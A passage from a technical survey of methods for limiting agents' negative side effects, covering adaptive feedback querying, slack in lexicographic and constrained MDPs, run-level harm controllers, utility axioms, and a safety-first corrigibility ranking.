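Since each kind of feedback has its own weakness, an agent might do better by combining several. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a method that chooses both the states to ask about and the form of feedback to request. It adds three forms to those above:

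- *Annotated* approvals and corrections, in which the person also states whether the harm is mild or severe. This removes the main weakness of strict approval.
- *Rankings*, in which the person picks the safer of two actions.
- *Gaze*, which compares the result of an action with where the person is looking.

The agent converts every answer into a label of no harm, mild harm or severe harm, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. If an action is unacceptable but its severity is unknown, the agent labels it as severe. Rankings have their own bias because the agent labels the chosen action as harmless and the other as severely harmful, even if both are harmless. If four actions in five are harmless, about 64% of random pairs contain no harmful action, and in each of these pairs the agent wrongly labels one action as severely harmful.

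To decide where to ask, the method groups states with similar features, such as concrete, grass, and grass with a puddle. It asks at least one question about each group and asks more about groups where its earlier predictions were wrong. It measures the error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(l) log(p(l)/q(l)), summed over the three labels l.

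Here p contains the share of each label in the feedback for a state, and q contains the shares that the model predicted. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues, 2026), a later journal article on the method, gives the example of a state with four actions, all predicted to be harmless. A person then rejects one of them, so q = (1, 0, 0) and p = (0.75, 0, 0.25). The divergence is infinite because the model gave severe harm a probability of zero, so a program has to replace such zeros with small numbers. With q = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the divergence is about 0.60, while a correct prediction would give 0.

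To decide how to ask, the agent gives each form of feedback f a score and picks the highest. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score in the preprint by Anand and Saisubramanian is

ψ/(V·c) + √(log t / n),

where ψ is the probability that the person will answer in this form, c is the effort it costs them, t is the number of the current round, and n is the number of answers already received in this form. V is the divergence that remained between feedback and predictions after the agent last learned from this form. The first term therefore favours feedback that people give readily and that the model can reproduce, and the second gives rarely used forms another chance. The score has a weakness, because V is small when a form has taught the model well, but also when its answers contained nothing new.

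In simulations, corrections again worked with few queries, while approval needed many more. Combining forms of feedback generally helped, but the best order varied. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a pushing problem, but after them in a problem with breakable vases. Anand and Saisubramanian therefore argue for letting the agent choose the order. Their method matched or outperformed the alternatives they tested, including one that always requested the feedback that took the least effort to give.

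Anand and colleagues also tested the method with 30 people and a robot arm. The arm had to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting other objects. Each participant trained it in four ways, and the table shows the resulting average penalties.

| Method | Average penalty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive choice of states and form | 3.83 | 1.21 |
| Earlier method that adapts only the form | 5.00 | 0.00 |
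| Adaptive choice of states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 |
| Random states, adaptive choice of form | 11.55 | 1.57 |

Both adaptive choices clearly mattered, since replacing either one more than doubled the penalty. The advantage over the earlier method is less certain, because the difference of 1.17 is smaller than one standard error. Participants rated the workload of approval at 2.11 on a seven-point scale and that of demonstrations at 2.62. The full adaptive method scored 2.34 and the earlier method 2.64, but the only significant difference between training methods in the follow-up tests was between the earlier method and the one with random states.

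### Adaptive querying without slack

The two adaptive-querying papers keep the learned penalty but drop the lexicographic order and the slack. In terms of costs, their planner minimizes the weighted sum θ₁C₁ + θ₂C₂, with both weights set to 1 in all the simulations. The journal article uses δ for the divergence at which the agent may stop asking questions, not for slack.

Without slack, nothing limits how much longer the task can take. The papers report these average task costs in simulation:

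| Problem | Fastest policy | Perfect knowledge of the harm | Adaptive querying, 2024 | Adaptive querying, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation | 36.1 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 64.8 |
| Vases | 36.0 | 54.5 | 63.0 | 52.7 |
| Pushing a box | 39.8 | 44.6 | 46.2 | 48.3 |

In the 2026 results, the adaptive method raised the task cost by 79%, 46% and 21%, although Anand and colleagues write that it does not affect task performance substantially. Much of this increase comes from the weights. Even with perfect knowledge of the harm, the cost of the navigation task was 42% higher than under the fastest policy, because with equal weights the robot will spend up to 10 units of time to prevent one severe side effect. The remaining 13 units of the navigation increase may come from errors in the learned penalties. The 2024 figure for that problem has a standard error of 13.7, so the apparent increase between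 the two papers may be partly due to chance.

A slack of 15%, the slack used in the box-pushing tests with unavoidable harm, would have limited the navigation cost to about 41.5, however wrong the penalties were. Adaptive querying could be combined with such a limit because it produces a penalty for each state and action, which is all the augmented MDP needs, and its rules for choosing questions do not depend on how the planner uses the answers. Neither paper tests this combination.

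## How large the slack should be

The 15% in that comparison is a rule of thumb, and a slack of the wrong size can make the method pointless. In the four-route example, a robot that must choose a single route takes A when the slack is 1, with a penalty of 20, and does no harm when the slack is 6. When the harm is avoidable, a program can compute the slack from the agent's model, and Saisubramanian and colleagues give a short procedure for this. Otherwise, they leave the choice to the user.

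### Computing the slack that removes all harm

The procedure needs the agent's model and a function that gives the probability of a side effect for each action in each state.

1. Set δ to infinity.
2. Solve the task as usual and record its lowest cost from the start state, V₁*.
3. Go through every state and action. If the action can cause a side effect there, disable it by setting its transition probabilities to 0. Leave all other actions as they are.
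4. Check whether the reduced model still has a solution. If it has none, return infinity.
5. Otherwise, solve the task again with the remaining actions and record the lowest cost, V₁⁰.
6. Return δ = |V₁⁰ − V₁*|.

For the four routes, the first solve gives 10. Step 3 disables A, B and C, so the second solve gives 16 for D, and the result is 16 − 10 = 6. The absolute value matters only for models that use rewards. With costs, removing actions can never lower the minimum, so the difference is never negative.

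If a program sets all of a harmful action's transition probabilities to 0, it must also remove that action from the list of choices. Otherwise the solver adds the cost of one step to an empty sum, and the harmful action appears to be the lowest-cost way to finish. In a discounted problem, step 4 must also check that the agent can still reach the goal, because circling forever has a finite cost, such as 20 at γ = 0.95 and a cost of 1 per step. If the fastest route costs 10 and no harmless route exists, a program without this check would wrongly return a slack of 10.

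Saisubramanian and colleagues prove by contradiction that the procedure returns the smallest slack that avoids all harm. If the result were too low or too high, either a harmful action would still be enabled or one of the two solves would not be optimal, and the procedure rules out both. The result also follows directly. A policy is harmless exactly when it never takes a harmful action in any state it reaches, so the harmless policies are those the reduced model allows. The lowest cost among them is V₁⁰. A slack of V₁⁰ − V₁* admits the policy with that cost, and any smaller slack excludes every harmless policy. Randomizing can't reduce the required slack, because a policy that sometimes takes a harmful action isn't harmless.

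### When the estimate is wrong

The proof assumes that the harm is avoidable, that the agent knows which actions cause it, and that both solves are exact. The second assumption is the most likely to fail, because a newly deployed agent has to learn from feedback which actions are harmful. Suppose the robot has missed B's side effect. The procedure then disables only A and C, finds that B takes 12 units of time, and returns a slack of 2. The robot takes B, expecting no harm, but causes 5 points of harm. A larger slack would not help, because B would still look harmless and faster than D.

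The opposite error wastes time. Suppose a fifth, harmless route takes 50 units, and the agent wrongly believes that D does harm. The procedure then returns a slack of 40, and the robot takes the 50-unit route, which is 34 units longer than the equally harmless D. A fixed slack limits the loss on the task even when the penalty function is wrong, but an estimated slack doesn't give this protection because it depends on what the agent has learned about harm.

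Even a correct estimate doesn't limit the delay. If D took 160 units, the procedure would return a slack of 150. Step 5 has already found the fastest harmless policy, which the robot will follow, so planning with the full estimated slack amounts to forbidding harm. To protect the task, the user has to state a maximum slack, and the planner should use either that or the estimate, whichever is smaller. Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user set the slack whenever the estimate exceeds what the user will tolerate.

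When penalties are learned, the designer also needs a threshold below which an action counts as harmless. If one tree in a forest of 100 predicts a penalty of 10 and the others predict 0, the average is 0.1. A strict test for zero would disable the action, and a few such predictions in a narrow passage could make the procedure return infinity.

Small errors in the two solves matter more when the planner must pick a single route than when it can randomize. If the procedure returns 5.99 instead of 6, the best single route changes from D to C, and the penalty rises from 0 to 4. A planner that can randomize takes D with probability 0.9975 and B otherwise, for an expected penalty of 0.0125. Adding the solver's possible error to the estimate avoids the problem.

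The slack is estimated for the total from the start state, so the planner must also apply it to that total. If LVI converts the 6 units into a local slack of (1 − γ)δ = 0.3, it removes D and sends the robot along A. Saisubramanian and colleagues give this formula when they introduce the lexicographic MDP. They say their experiments used a lexicographic variant of LAO* with γ = 0.95, but not whether it applied δ to the total or η to each choice.

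The driving results suggest a looser rule than the formula. Slowing down over a puddle immediately adds one unit to the task cost, so its loss is 1. At γ = 0.95, a journey at full speed costs at most 20, and the estimated slack was typically within 15% of the task cost, or at most 3. The formula then gives a local slack of at most 0.15, which would never let the car slow down. Learning still greatly reduced the splashes, though some of the improvement may have come from equally short routes without puddles.

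### What each unit of slack buys

Saisubramanian and colleagues themselves point out a weakness of the estimate. The planner uses all of its slack even if the last part barely reduces the penalty. In their example, a slack of 50% of the optimal task value avoids all harm, while a slack of 25% leaves an expected penalty of 3. The procedure returns 50%, although many users would not give up another 25% of the optimal value to avoid an expected penalty of 3.

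The four routes have the same problem. If the planner can randomize, the harm falls as follows:

| Slack | Penalty removed over this range | Penalty removed per unit of slack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 2 to 6 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Above 6 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated slack of 6 doesn't reflect how the benefit of extra slack changes over the range. A designer can see this by plotting the lowest achievable penalty against the slack. The penalty falls steeply up to a slack of 2 and much more slowly after that. Each point on the plot requires solving the problem again with a different limit.

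The linear program also gives the slope directly, because the solver reports a *dual price* for each constraint, which is the rate at which the optimum changes as the limit moves. For the limit on task cost, the dual price (ignoring its sign) is the number of penalty points that one more unit of slack would remove. At δ = 4 it is 1.25, the same as the weight CARL found. Exactly at δ = 2, where the slope changes, the solver may report any value from 1.25 to 7.5, so the designer should check the slope on both sides.

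With randomized policies, the dual price never rises as the slack grows, because mixing two policies can reach every point on the straight line between them. The designer can therefore increase the slack until another unit no longer seems worthwhile. Miura and colleagues saw a related pattern in their plots of cost against slack. When the limits were tight, more slack often moved the solution further in the same direction.

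This stopping rule can fail for single routes. Going from B to C adds 2 units of time and saves 1 point, but going on to D adds another 2 units and saves 4 more points. Someone willing to accept one extra unit of time per point saved would reject C and stop at B. D would have suited them better because it saves 5 points for 4 units, so they need to see all the routes before choosing.

Users who set a slack don't have to say how many minutes a clean rug is worth, but choosing a slack from the plot implies an answer. A user who picks 4 accepts a rate of 1.25 points per unit of time, and one who picks 2 could have any rate between 1.25 and 7.5 in mind. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, ask for the rate instead. Their planner counts the facts that differ between the start and the end of a plan and adds a weight ω to the plan's cost for each one. In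 their example, a truck can deliver two packages by either of two plans of equal cost. One plan leaves the truck in a new place and changes six facts, while the other returns it to where it started and changes four. Any positive weight favours the second plan. With ω = 1, the planner would accept up to 2 more units of cost to avoid those two changes. The weight sets how much extra cost the planner will accept per change avoided but, unlike slack, doesn't limit the total delay. With slack, the rate depends on the problem.

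Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right slack is hard because the user has to understand the trade-off. They suggest changing the procedure to present solutions for a range of slacks, so that users can compare them and pick one.

### Unavoidable harm and the 15% rule

If every route does some harm, the procedure returns infinity, which gives the planner no usable slack. In that case, Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15% of the expected task cost, based on their estimates for avoidable harm. Those estimates came from only five layouts each of two grid problems. They reflect how far apart the rugs and puddles were on those grids, so there is little reason to expect the same figure in a real house.

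Another driving problem needed more slack. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) reduce harm by changing the surroundings, for example by lowering a speed limit or filling potholes. Their slack limits how much the task cost may rise after such a change. They varied it from 0 to 25% of the optimal task cost on a 25 × 15 grid with potholes. A slack of 15% reduced the penalty considerably if the user tolerated at least 15% of the original harm. In the 2022 version of this work, Saisubramanian and colleagues chose 25% because at that level the car avoided the harm no matter how much of it the user tolerated.

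In the four-route example, a slack of 15% allows a loss of 1.5 units out of 10. B loses 2 units, so no single detour fits within the limit, and the robot takes A with its penalty of 20. A random policy can take B with probability 3/4 and A otherwise. This loses exactly 1.5 units on average and reduces the expected penalty to 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 8.75. The result is the same with or without D. Taking the harmless route would require a slack of 60%.

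When harm is unavoidable, a designer can still get a finite estimate of the slack by changing the second solve. The planner finds the lowest penalty of any policy that reaches the goal, then the lowest task cost among the policies with that penalty, instead of disabling harmful actions. Without D, the lowest penalty is C's 4 and the estimate is 14 − 10 = 4. With D, the estimate is still 6. This method has the same weakness as the original, because without D the last 2 of the 4 units of slack reduce the penalty by only 1 point.

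If the owner can change the surroundings, the robot may need no slack. Covering the rug with a protective sheet makes route A harmless, and it is still the fastest route. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested this approach in a box-pushing problem with 24 possible changes and a slack of 0. After seeing at most five of the robot's runs, their simulated designer found a change that avoided the harm without altering the robot's policy. The owner has to lay the sheet only once, while a robot that takes route D loses 6 units of time on every delivery.

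### Using less than the estimated slack

For problems with avoidable harm, Saisubramanian and colleagues also varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the estimate. The agents had learned from 7,000 human answers or 100 practice runs. Harm tended to fall as the slack rose, while the task cost changed little. The researchers conclude that the estimates are reasonable and affect the task only slightly.

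The task cost changes little largely because the slack estimates are small. If the full slack is at most 15% of the task cost, allowing all of it instead of 40% raises the limit by at most 9% of the task cost. The change could be larger in a problem where the harmless route took twice as long.

The range also leaves out the part where slack may matter most. For the four routes, the same percentages give these penalties:

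| Share of the estimate | Slack | Best single route | Its penalty | Penalty of the best random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | A | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.2 | A | 20 | 11 |
| 40% | 2.4 | B | 5 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 3.6 | B | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 4.8 | C | 4 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 6 | D | 0 | 0 |

Here a slack of 40% of the estimate removes at least three quarters of the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues included results without slack, but testing values between 0 and 40% would show whether a much smaller slack also gives most of the benefit in their problems.

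### Slack in the user's own units

A user who sets the slack directly will probably think in minutes, but with discounting, each later minute adds less to the task cost. At γ = 0.95 and one step per minute, a 10-minute trip has a discounted cost of 8.0 and a 16-minute trip has one of 11.2, so allowing 6 extra minutes takes a slack of about 3.2. Adding 6 minutes to a 60-minute trip raises the discounted cost by only 0.24. If the slack stays at 3.2 for the longer trip, the robot may never arrive, because the discounted cost of an endless trip is only 0.92 higher than that of a 60-minute one. The designer has to convert minutes to slack separately for each trip or plan without discounting.

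The user can also state the slack as a percentage. The better form depends on how the harm is distributed. If avoiding one rug requires a 6-minute detour, a 15% slack is too small for a 10-minute trip and larger than necessary for a 60-minute trip, where it allows 9 minutes. If a road has 3 puddles in every 20 moves and slowing down for each adds one unit of time, 15% is exactly enough for a journey of any length.

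When the model uses rewards, a percentage slack depends on the size of the reward for finishing the task. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for delivering the box and loses one point per minute. The best route takes 10 minutes and has a value of 90, so a slack of 15% allows 13.5 extra minutes, whereas 15% of the route's time would be 1.5. Raising the delivery reward to 1,000 would increase the slack to 148.5 minutes, although the routes and their times haven't changed. An absolute slack doesn't have this problem. With either kind, the limit on task cost is measured from the optimum, so a new shortcut lowers it.

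The same person may also want different slacks in different situations. Wray and colleagues give the example of a factory that puts quality first with no slack at critical stages of production, and elsewhere puts cost first with some slack to improve time and quality.

The person who sets the slack may not be the one who suffers the harm. A passenger who gives the car no slack arrives sooner, but the car splashes pedestrians. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the penalty depend on the user's tolerance, so a passenger who doesn't mind splashing people can set both the slack and the penalty to suit themselves. Conversely, a city could demand a large slack, which would keep pavements cleaner but make passengers' trips longer. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein simulate 10 to 300 cars with a public authority that changes the roads. Each car had a slack of 25% of its own optimal cost, and the authority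 had to respect every car's limit, so it could not offset a long delay to one car with savings for the others.

### What people have said they would accept

The evidence on how people choose such tolerances is indirect. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give detailed figures from a survey about a household robot and a self-driving car, probably the same one Saisubramanian described in the 2021 talk. They invited 300 people over 30 and analysed 180 valid responses for each product, slightly fewer than the talk reported.

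| Side effect | Respondents willing to tolerate it |
|---|---|
| Car drives fast through potholes, giving a bumpy ride | 87.8% |
| Robot sprays water on the wall | 76.7% |
| Car brakes hard at stop signs | 57.2% |

On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents' average tolerance of the side effects was 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car. About half said the side effects would not affect their trust in the product. Another 34% for the robot and 43% for the car said their trust might suffer if the problem did not improve over time.

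These answers measure tolerance for harm, not willingness to wait. The more a person minds a wet wall, the more slack they might grant the robot to avoid it. The difference between potholes and hard braking still suggests that people would accept a longer delay to prevent more serious harm. A single slack set in advance can't account for this, because it allows the same extra time for either.

The answers about remedies come closer to measuring how much people would give up to avoid side effects. For the car, the remedy was a sensor that detects potholes and limits the speed, so installing it also meant accepting a slower ride. Of the respondents, 92.5% were willing to install it, and 62% of those would pay $50 for it. For the robot, 74% would put a protective sheet on the surface, and 64% of those would buy it for $10 if the manufacturer didn't supply it. People may overstate in a survey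 what they would pay, and none of these answers shows how many minutes of delay they would accept.

The talk reported that respondents would generally accept a longer route, but gave no figure for how much longer. Saisubramanian suggests that they were more willing to accept one for the car because human drivers also take longer routes to avoid bumps. A more direct study would show people several routes, with the time each takes and the damage it causes, and record which one they choose. Each choice would show an acceptable slack and a range for the exchange rate between time and damage.

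## Comparison with constrained MDPs and with safety-first orders

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) optimizes one objective while keeping the others within fixed limits. Slack planning is closely related, since the linear program solves it as a series of CMDPs. But researchers who use CMDPs for safety usually limit the harm and optimize the task, so that the planner

minimizes V₁(π) among all policies with V₂(π) ≤ c,

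where c is a number set in advance. This *harm cap* differs from slack in two ways. It limits the side-effect penalty instead of the task cost, and it doesn't depend on the best result that any policy can achieve.

### Limiting harm or limiting task cost

On the four routes, a harm cap of 5 gives B, the fastest route with a penalty of at most 5, and a cap of 0 gives D. Slacks of 2 and 6 give the same two routes. The match also holds when the planner can choose at random:

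| Slack δ | Lowest penalty within the slack | Lowest task cost with that penalty as the cap | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | A |
| 1 | 12.5 | 11 | A 1/2, B 1/2 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | B |
| 4 | 2.5 | 14 | B 1/2, D 1/2 |
| 6 | 0 | 16 | D |

No policy can reach a penalty of 2.5 in less than 14 units of time. If one did, the robot could mix it with a little of D and get below 2.5 within 14 units, but 2.5 is the lowest penalty that 14 units allow. Both methods therefore trace the same trade-off curve, and a designer who can see the whole curve can use either. The choice matters when the designer has to set the number without seeing the curve, or when the curve later changes.

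A harm cap can leave the agent with no acceptable plan. If route D closes, the lowest penalty is 4, so no route meets a cap of 3. In the constrained approach that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe in their survey, the agent stops operating if it can't avoid the side effects. Stopping is right for a machine that might injure someone, but most owners would rather have a slightly dirty rug than a robot that doesn't move. Slack planning has a solution whenever the task does, and with a slack of 4 the robot takes C. The drawback is that it also has a solution when every route does grave harm.

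The two methods also depend on the penalty function in different ways. Multiplying every penalty by 10 doesn't affect slack planning, because it only compares penalties with one another. Under a harm cap of 5, the same change moves the robot from B to D, because B's penalty is now 50. The user has to state the cap in the same units as the learned penalties, and "5 points per trip" means little to someone who doesn't know that a mildly soiled cell counts as 5. If the robot has wrongly learned that D does harm, a fixed slack still limits the length of its detours, but a harm cap doesn't.

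### A fixed limit or one relative to the optimum

A designer can limit either the side-effect penalty or the task cost, and can make the limit either fixed or relative to the best achievable value, which gives four rules. The usual harm cap is a fixed limit on the penalty, and the usual slack is a relative limit on task cost. A *time budget* is a fixed limit on task cost. The fourth rule is slack planning with the two objectives swapped. It first finds the lowest penalty of any policy that reaches the goal, then picks the fastest policy whose penalty is within some margin of it.

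The next table compares the four rules on single routes. All of them choose D at first. The shortcut is a new route, E, that takes 5 units of time and has a penalty of 30.

| Change | Slack of 6 | Time budget of 16 | Harm cap of 3 | Harm within 3 of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | D | D | D | D |
| Shortcut E opens | A | D | D | D |
| Every route takes 7 units longer | D | no solution | D | D |
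| D closes | C | C | no solution | B |
| D takes 160 units | C | C | D | D |

Adding the shortcut raises the robot's penalty from 0 to 20, even though the robot doesn't take it. The shortcut lowers V₁* from 10 to 5, so a slack of 6 now allows at most 11 units of time instead of 16. Only E and A meet this limit, and the robot chooses A because it has the lower penalty. For the robot to choose D again, the user would have to raise the slack to 11.

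Random choice reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The best mixture within 11 units takes B six times in seven and E, the most harmful route, once in seven, for an expected penalty of about 8.6.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the user meant by "up to six minutes longer". A user who compares the robot with the fastest possible delivery can reasonably expect a faster delivery once a faster route exists. But a user who had accepted a 16-minute delivery probably didn't want to lose a rug because the house gained a new corridor. A designer can protect the second user by setting the limit to the larger of V₁* + δ and the time already accepted. The problem always remains solvable under this limit, which here would stay at 16 minutes.

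A time budget has the opposite weakness. If roadworks add 7 minutes to every route, even A takes 17, and no policy meets a budget of 16. A slack of 6 still works because it is measured from the fastest route, so it now allows 23 minutes. Miura and colleagues consider this the main practical difference between the two models. A CMDP suits problems with a known budget, such as a full tank of fuel, while slack suits problems where people can state a tolerable loss more easily than a total.

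The distinction is not always sharp. The rescue problem that Miura and colleagues converted to slack was originally a CMDP whose fuel limit was half of what the vehicle would use if it minimized time alone. The planner received the limit as a fixed number, but the problem's designers had derived it from the time-optimal policy.

### Limiting both when harm depends on the whole run

Srivastava and colleagues limit both objectives in their method for side effects that depend on a whole run, such as driving fast through puddles for more than a quarter of a journey. They call it *controller-assisted safe planning* (CASP). Each complete run belongs to one category: no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. The planner minimizes task cost under two kinds of limit:

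- The task cost may exceed V₁* by at most a slack, which they write ζ.
- The expected frequency of each harmful category c may not exceed a tolerance α_c.

The method's slack works differently from δ. The planner already minimizes task cost within the harm limits. If that minimum cost is within the slack, the slack has no effect on the policy, and if it isn't, the problem has no solution. On the four routes with a tolerance of zero harm, a slack of 6 or 600 gives D. With a slack of 4, there is no solution, whereas slack planning would return C.

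CASP predicts a run's category with a *finite-state controller*, a small machine with a fixed number of nodes. After each step, the controller receives a short description of what happened, such as the car driving fast through a puddle with no pedestrians nearby, and moves to another node with some probability. At the end of the run, it outputs the category. The designer has to supply the function that turns states and actions into these descriptions.

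The agent learns the controller from labelled runs. Since the data don't show which nodes the controller should have visited, Srivastava and colleagues use the *expectation–maximization* algorithm. It estimates how likely each sequence of nodes is under the current probabilities, adjusts the probabilities to fit those estimates, and repeats both steps.

The planner then combines every state with every node and solves one linear program over the pairs. A seven-node controller makes the problem seven times as large, whereas counting both steps and puddles exactly on a journey of up to 100 steps would take 5,151 combinations per state. But no finite controller can track an exact quarter of a journey of unlimited length, so the program enforces the harm limits only as accurately as the controller predicts harm.

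Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 15 × 15 grids with γ = 0.99. In the box-pushing problem, each move costs 1, picking up the box costs 2, and wrapping it in a protective sheet costs 5. The side effect is mild if the robot dirties up to 25% of the rug and severe above that. In the driving problem, going fast through puddles for more than a quarter of the route is a mild side effect, and doing so near pedestrians is a severe one.

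| Problem | Training runs | Test runs | Accuracy with 4 nodes | Accuracy with the chosen size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing | 75 | 305 | 67.0% | 91.4% (8 nodes) |
| Driving | 300 | 1,155 | 67.0% | 89.3% (7 nodes) |

These accuracies are probably somewhat too high. According to the algorithm in Srivastava (2023), *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*, a master's thesis on the same method, the program trains ten controllers from random starting values and keeps the one that does best on the test runs. A fair test would measure accuracy on runs that were not used to choose the controller.

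The next table gives the share of simulated runs, out of 10,000, that had a severe side effect. Both tolerances were zero, and the slack is a percentage of the lowest task cost.

| Method | Slack | Box-pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest policy | none | 95% | 100% |
| CASP | 15% | no solution | 0% |
| CASP | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| CASP | 25% | 0% | 0% |

CASP also avoided all mild side effects whenever it found a solution. In a simpler version where each action caused its own harm, a four-node controller was enough. CASP again found no solution for box-pushing at 15%, and in the other cases it left a side effect in at most 0.05% of runs.

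The earlier lexicographic planner, used as the comparison method, barely improved on the fastest policy, even with perfect knowledge of the harm and a slack of 25%. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to how the planner divides its slack among choices. In a tiny box-pushing problem with a slack of 5, wrapping the box saves the rug and uses exactly the permitted loss. But the planner allows a loss of only (1 − 0.99) × 5 = 0.05 per choice, so it rules out wrapping.

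In the driving problem, the same division leaves a local slack of at most 0.25, too little for the car to slow down over a puddle. This limitation comes from dividing the slack among states, although Srivastava and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of the LMDP. A lexicographic planner that applied the slack to the total from the start state would also wrap the box. The earlier planner is at a further disadvantage in the results for whole-run side effects, because it can't represent such harm at all.

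The controller may partly explain why no solution was found at 15% slack. In further tests with this slack, Srivastava allowed each kind of harm in at least 10% of runs. Srivastava and colleagues report that the eight-node controller then avoided all side effects in box-pushing. If so, a harmless policy existed within the 15% slack, and the strict limit excluded it because the controller predicted a small chance of harm. With learned predictions, a tolerance slightly above zero may work better than zero.

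A positive tolerance can permit harm more often than its value suggests, though, because the method discounts the frequency of harm. The controller outputs a category only when the run ends, so harm in a longer run counts for less. At γ = 0.99, a severe side effect in a run of 100 steps has a weight of about 0.37, so a tolerance of 0.1 would permit it in 27% of such runs.

### What the axioms say about strict orders

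A different comparison starts from preferences instead of algorithms. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman determine which preferences a single number can represent and which ones need a ranked list. They build on the *expected utility theorem* of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which concerns choices between *lotteries*, sets of possible outcomes with probabilities. The theorem has four axioms:

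1. **Completeness:** the person can compare any two lotteries.
2. **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
3. **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. **Continuity:** if q lies between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the person acts as if maximizing the expected value of one number. Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, representing the preferences may require a list of numbers, compared in lexicographic order.

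Shakerinava and colleagues add a condition under which the list needs exactly two numbers. They assume one outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Suppose injuring someone is such an outcome, and a robot can deliver a box in 10 or 16 minutes. No mixture of a 10-minute delivery and an injury is exactly as good as a 16-minute delivery, because any chance of injury makes the mixture worse, and without that chance it is simply the better 10-minute delivery. Continuity therefore fails, and no single number can represent these preferences. The first number in the list is the probability of staying safe. The second is the ordinary value of the task, which decides only between equally safe options.

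For sequences of steps, they also assume that past events don't change preferences about the future. The two numbers can then be computed recursively. The first, the probability of an unsafe ending, is the same as for the rest of the run. The second increases by the cost of the current step multiplied by the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. If a step costs 10 and an accident follows with probability 0.1, the step adds 9 to the second number.

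A single number may still suffice in one known environment, as Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose any two deterministic policies differ by at most 20 in task cost, and their accident probabilities are either equal or at least 0.001 apart. A penalty of more than 20,000 per accident always puts safety first. The same penalty could fail in another environment, where the accident probabilities of two policies might differ by only 0.0001.

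Under the strict order with discounting, at least one deterministic policy is optimal from every start state, as in an ordinary MDP. In a constrained MDP (CMDP), the optimal policy may have to randomize and may depend on the start state. This difference arises because a CMDP violates both independence and continuity, while the strict order violates only continuity.

Their theorems don't cover slack, and they mention it only when describing the work of Wray and colleagues. They use the name "lexicographic MDP" for the strict order alone. When the slack applies to the total from the start state, the planner solves a CMDP, so it shares the weaknesses of CMDPs. The four routes with a slack of 4 show how independence fails. B is better than D, because D exceeds the limit of 14. An equal mixture of B with itself is still B, with a penalty of 5. An equal mixture of D and B takes 14 units on average,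 which is within the limit, and has a penalty of 2.5, so it is better than B even though D alone is worse.

The best action at the junction where the four routes part depends on the start state. If the robot first passes a room where a detour of 2 units saves 20 points, and the slack is 4 for the whole trip, it uses 2 units on the detour and the other 2 on choosing B over A at the junction. If it starts at the junction, it has all 4 units left and chooses between B and D at random.

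Lexicographic value iteration keeps the two properties that CMDPs lose, because it solves an ordinary MDP after removing the actions that reduce task value too much. But it can miss a harmless route that is well within the total slack. A designer who wants slack therefore has to give up either these properties or the best use of the slack.

The axioms also cast doubt on whether a strict order describes what people want from a household robot. Shakerinava and colleagues limit lexicographic objectives to cases where people won't trade one objective for another, and note that such cases may be rare. Someone who allows slack is willing to trade task performance for fewer side effects, at least up to the slack.

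### Ranking safety above the task

Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first because they consider only harm that is undesirable but not catastrophic, caused by agents whose owners want the task done. Putting safety first works badly for such agents. If every route does some harm and standing still does none, a safety-first robot never sets off. If a harmless route exists, the robot takes it however long it is.

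These arguments don't apply to severe harm. A car that can't reach its destination without endangering a pedestrian should stay where it is, and a detour of 150 minutes is better than an injury. The slack model allows either order. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022), for instance, arranges objectives in a graph in which some constrain others, each with its own slack. It includes tests with three objectives: reaching a goal, avoiding one region and monitoring another. Whether the goal ranked above avoiding and monitoring or below them, more slack on the higher-ranked objectives improved results on the lower-ranked ones.

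Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, likewise use ranked objectives to impose safety constraints on agents that learn from experience.

The most detailed safety-first order comes from Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi ranks five objectives:

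1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Make only true statements.
4. Have little impact, measured by how much an action changes the prospects of a set of other goals.
5. Do the assigned task.

Side effects fall mainly under the fourth objective, so they rank above the task. Whether a soiled rug counts as a side effect depends on the chosen goals. If none of them involves a clean floor, the impact measure may not register the damage.

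Nayebi's agent approximates a lexicographic order by optimizing one weighted sum, with weights α₁ to α₅ far enough apart that a higher objective takes priority over lower ones. If the task's value lies between −B and B, one policy can beat another on the task by at most 2B, so ruling out an impact of size c requires cα₄ > 2Bα₅. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, α₄ must be more than 20 times α₅. An impact of 0.001 could still be worth causing for a large enough gain on the task, which a strict lexicographic order would never allow.

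Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, an agent with suitable weights waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and has minimal impact. If the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly, the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to the errors. Slack planning gives no such guarantees against harm.

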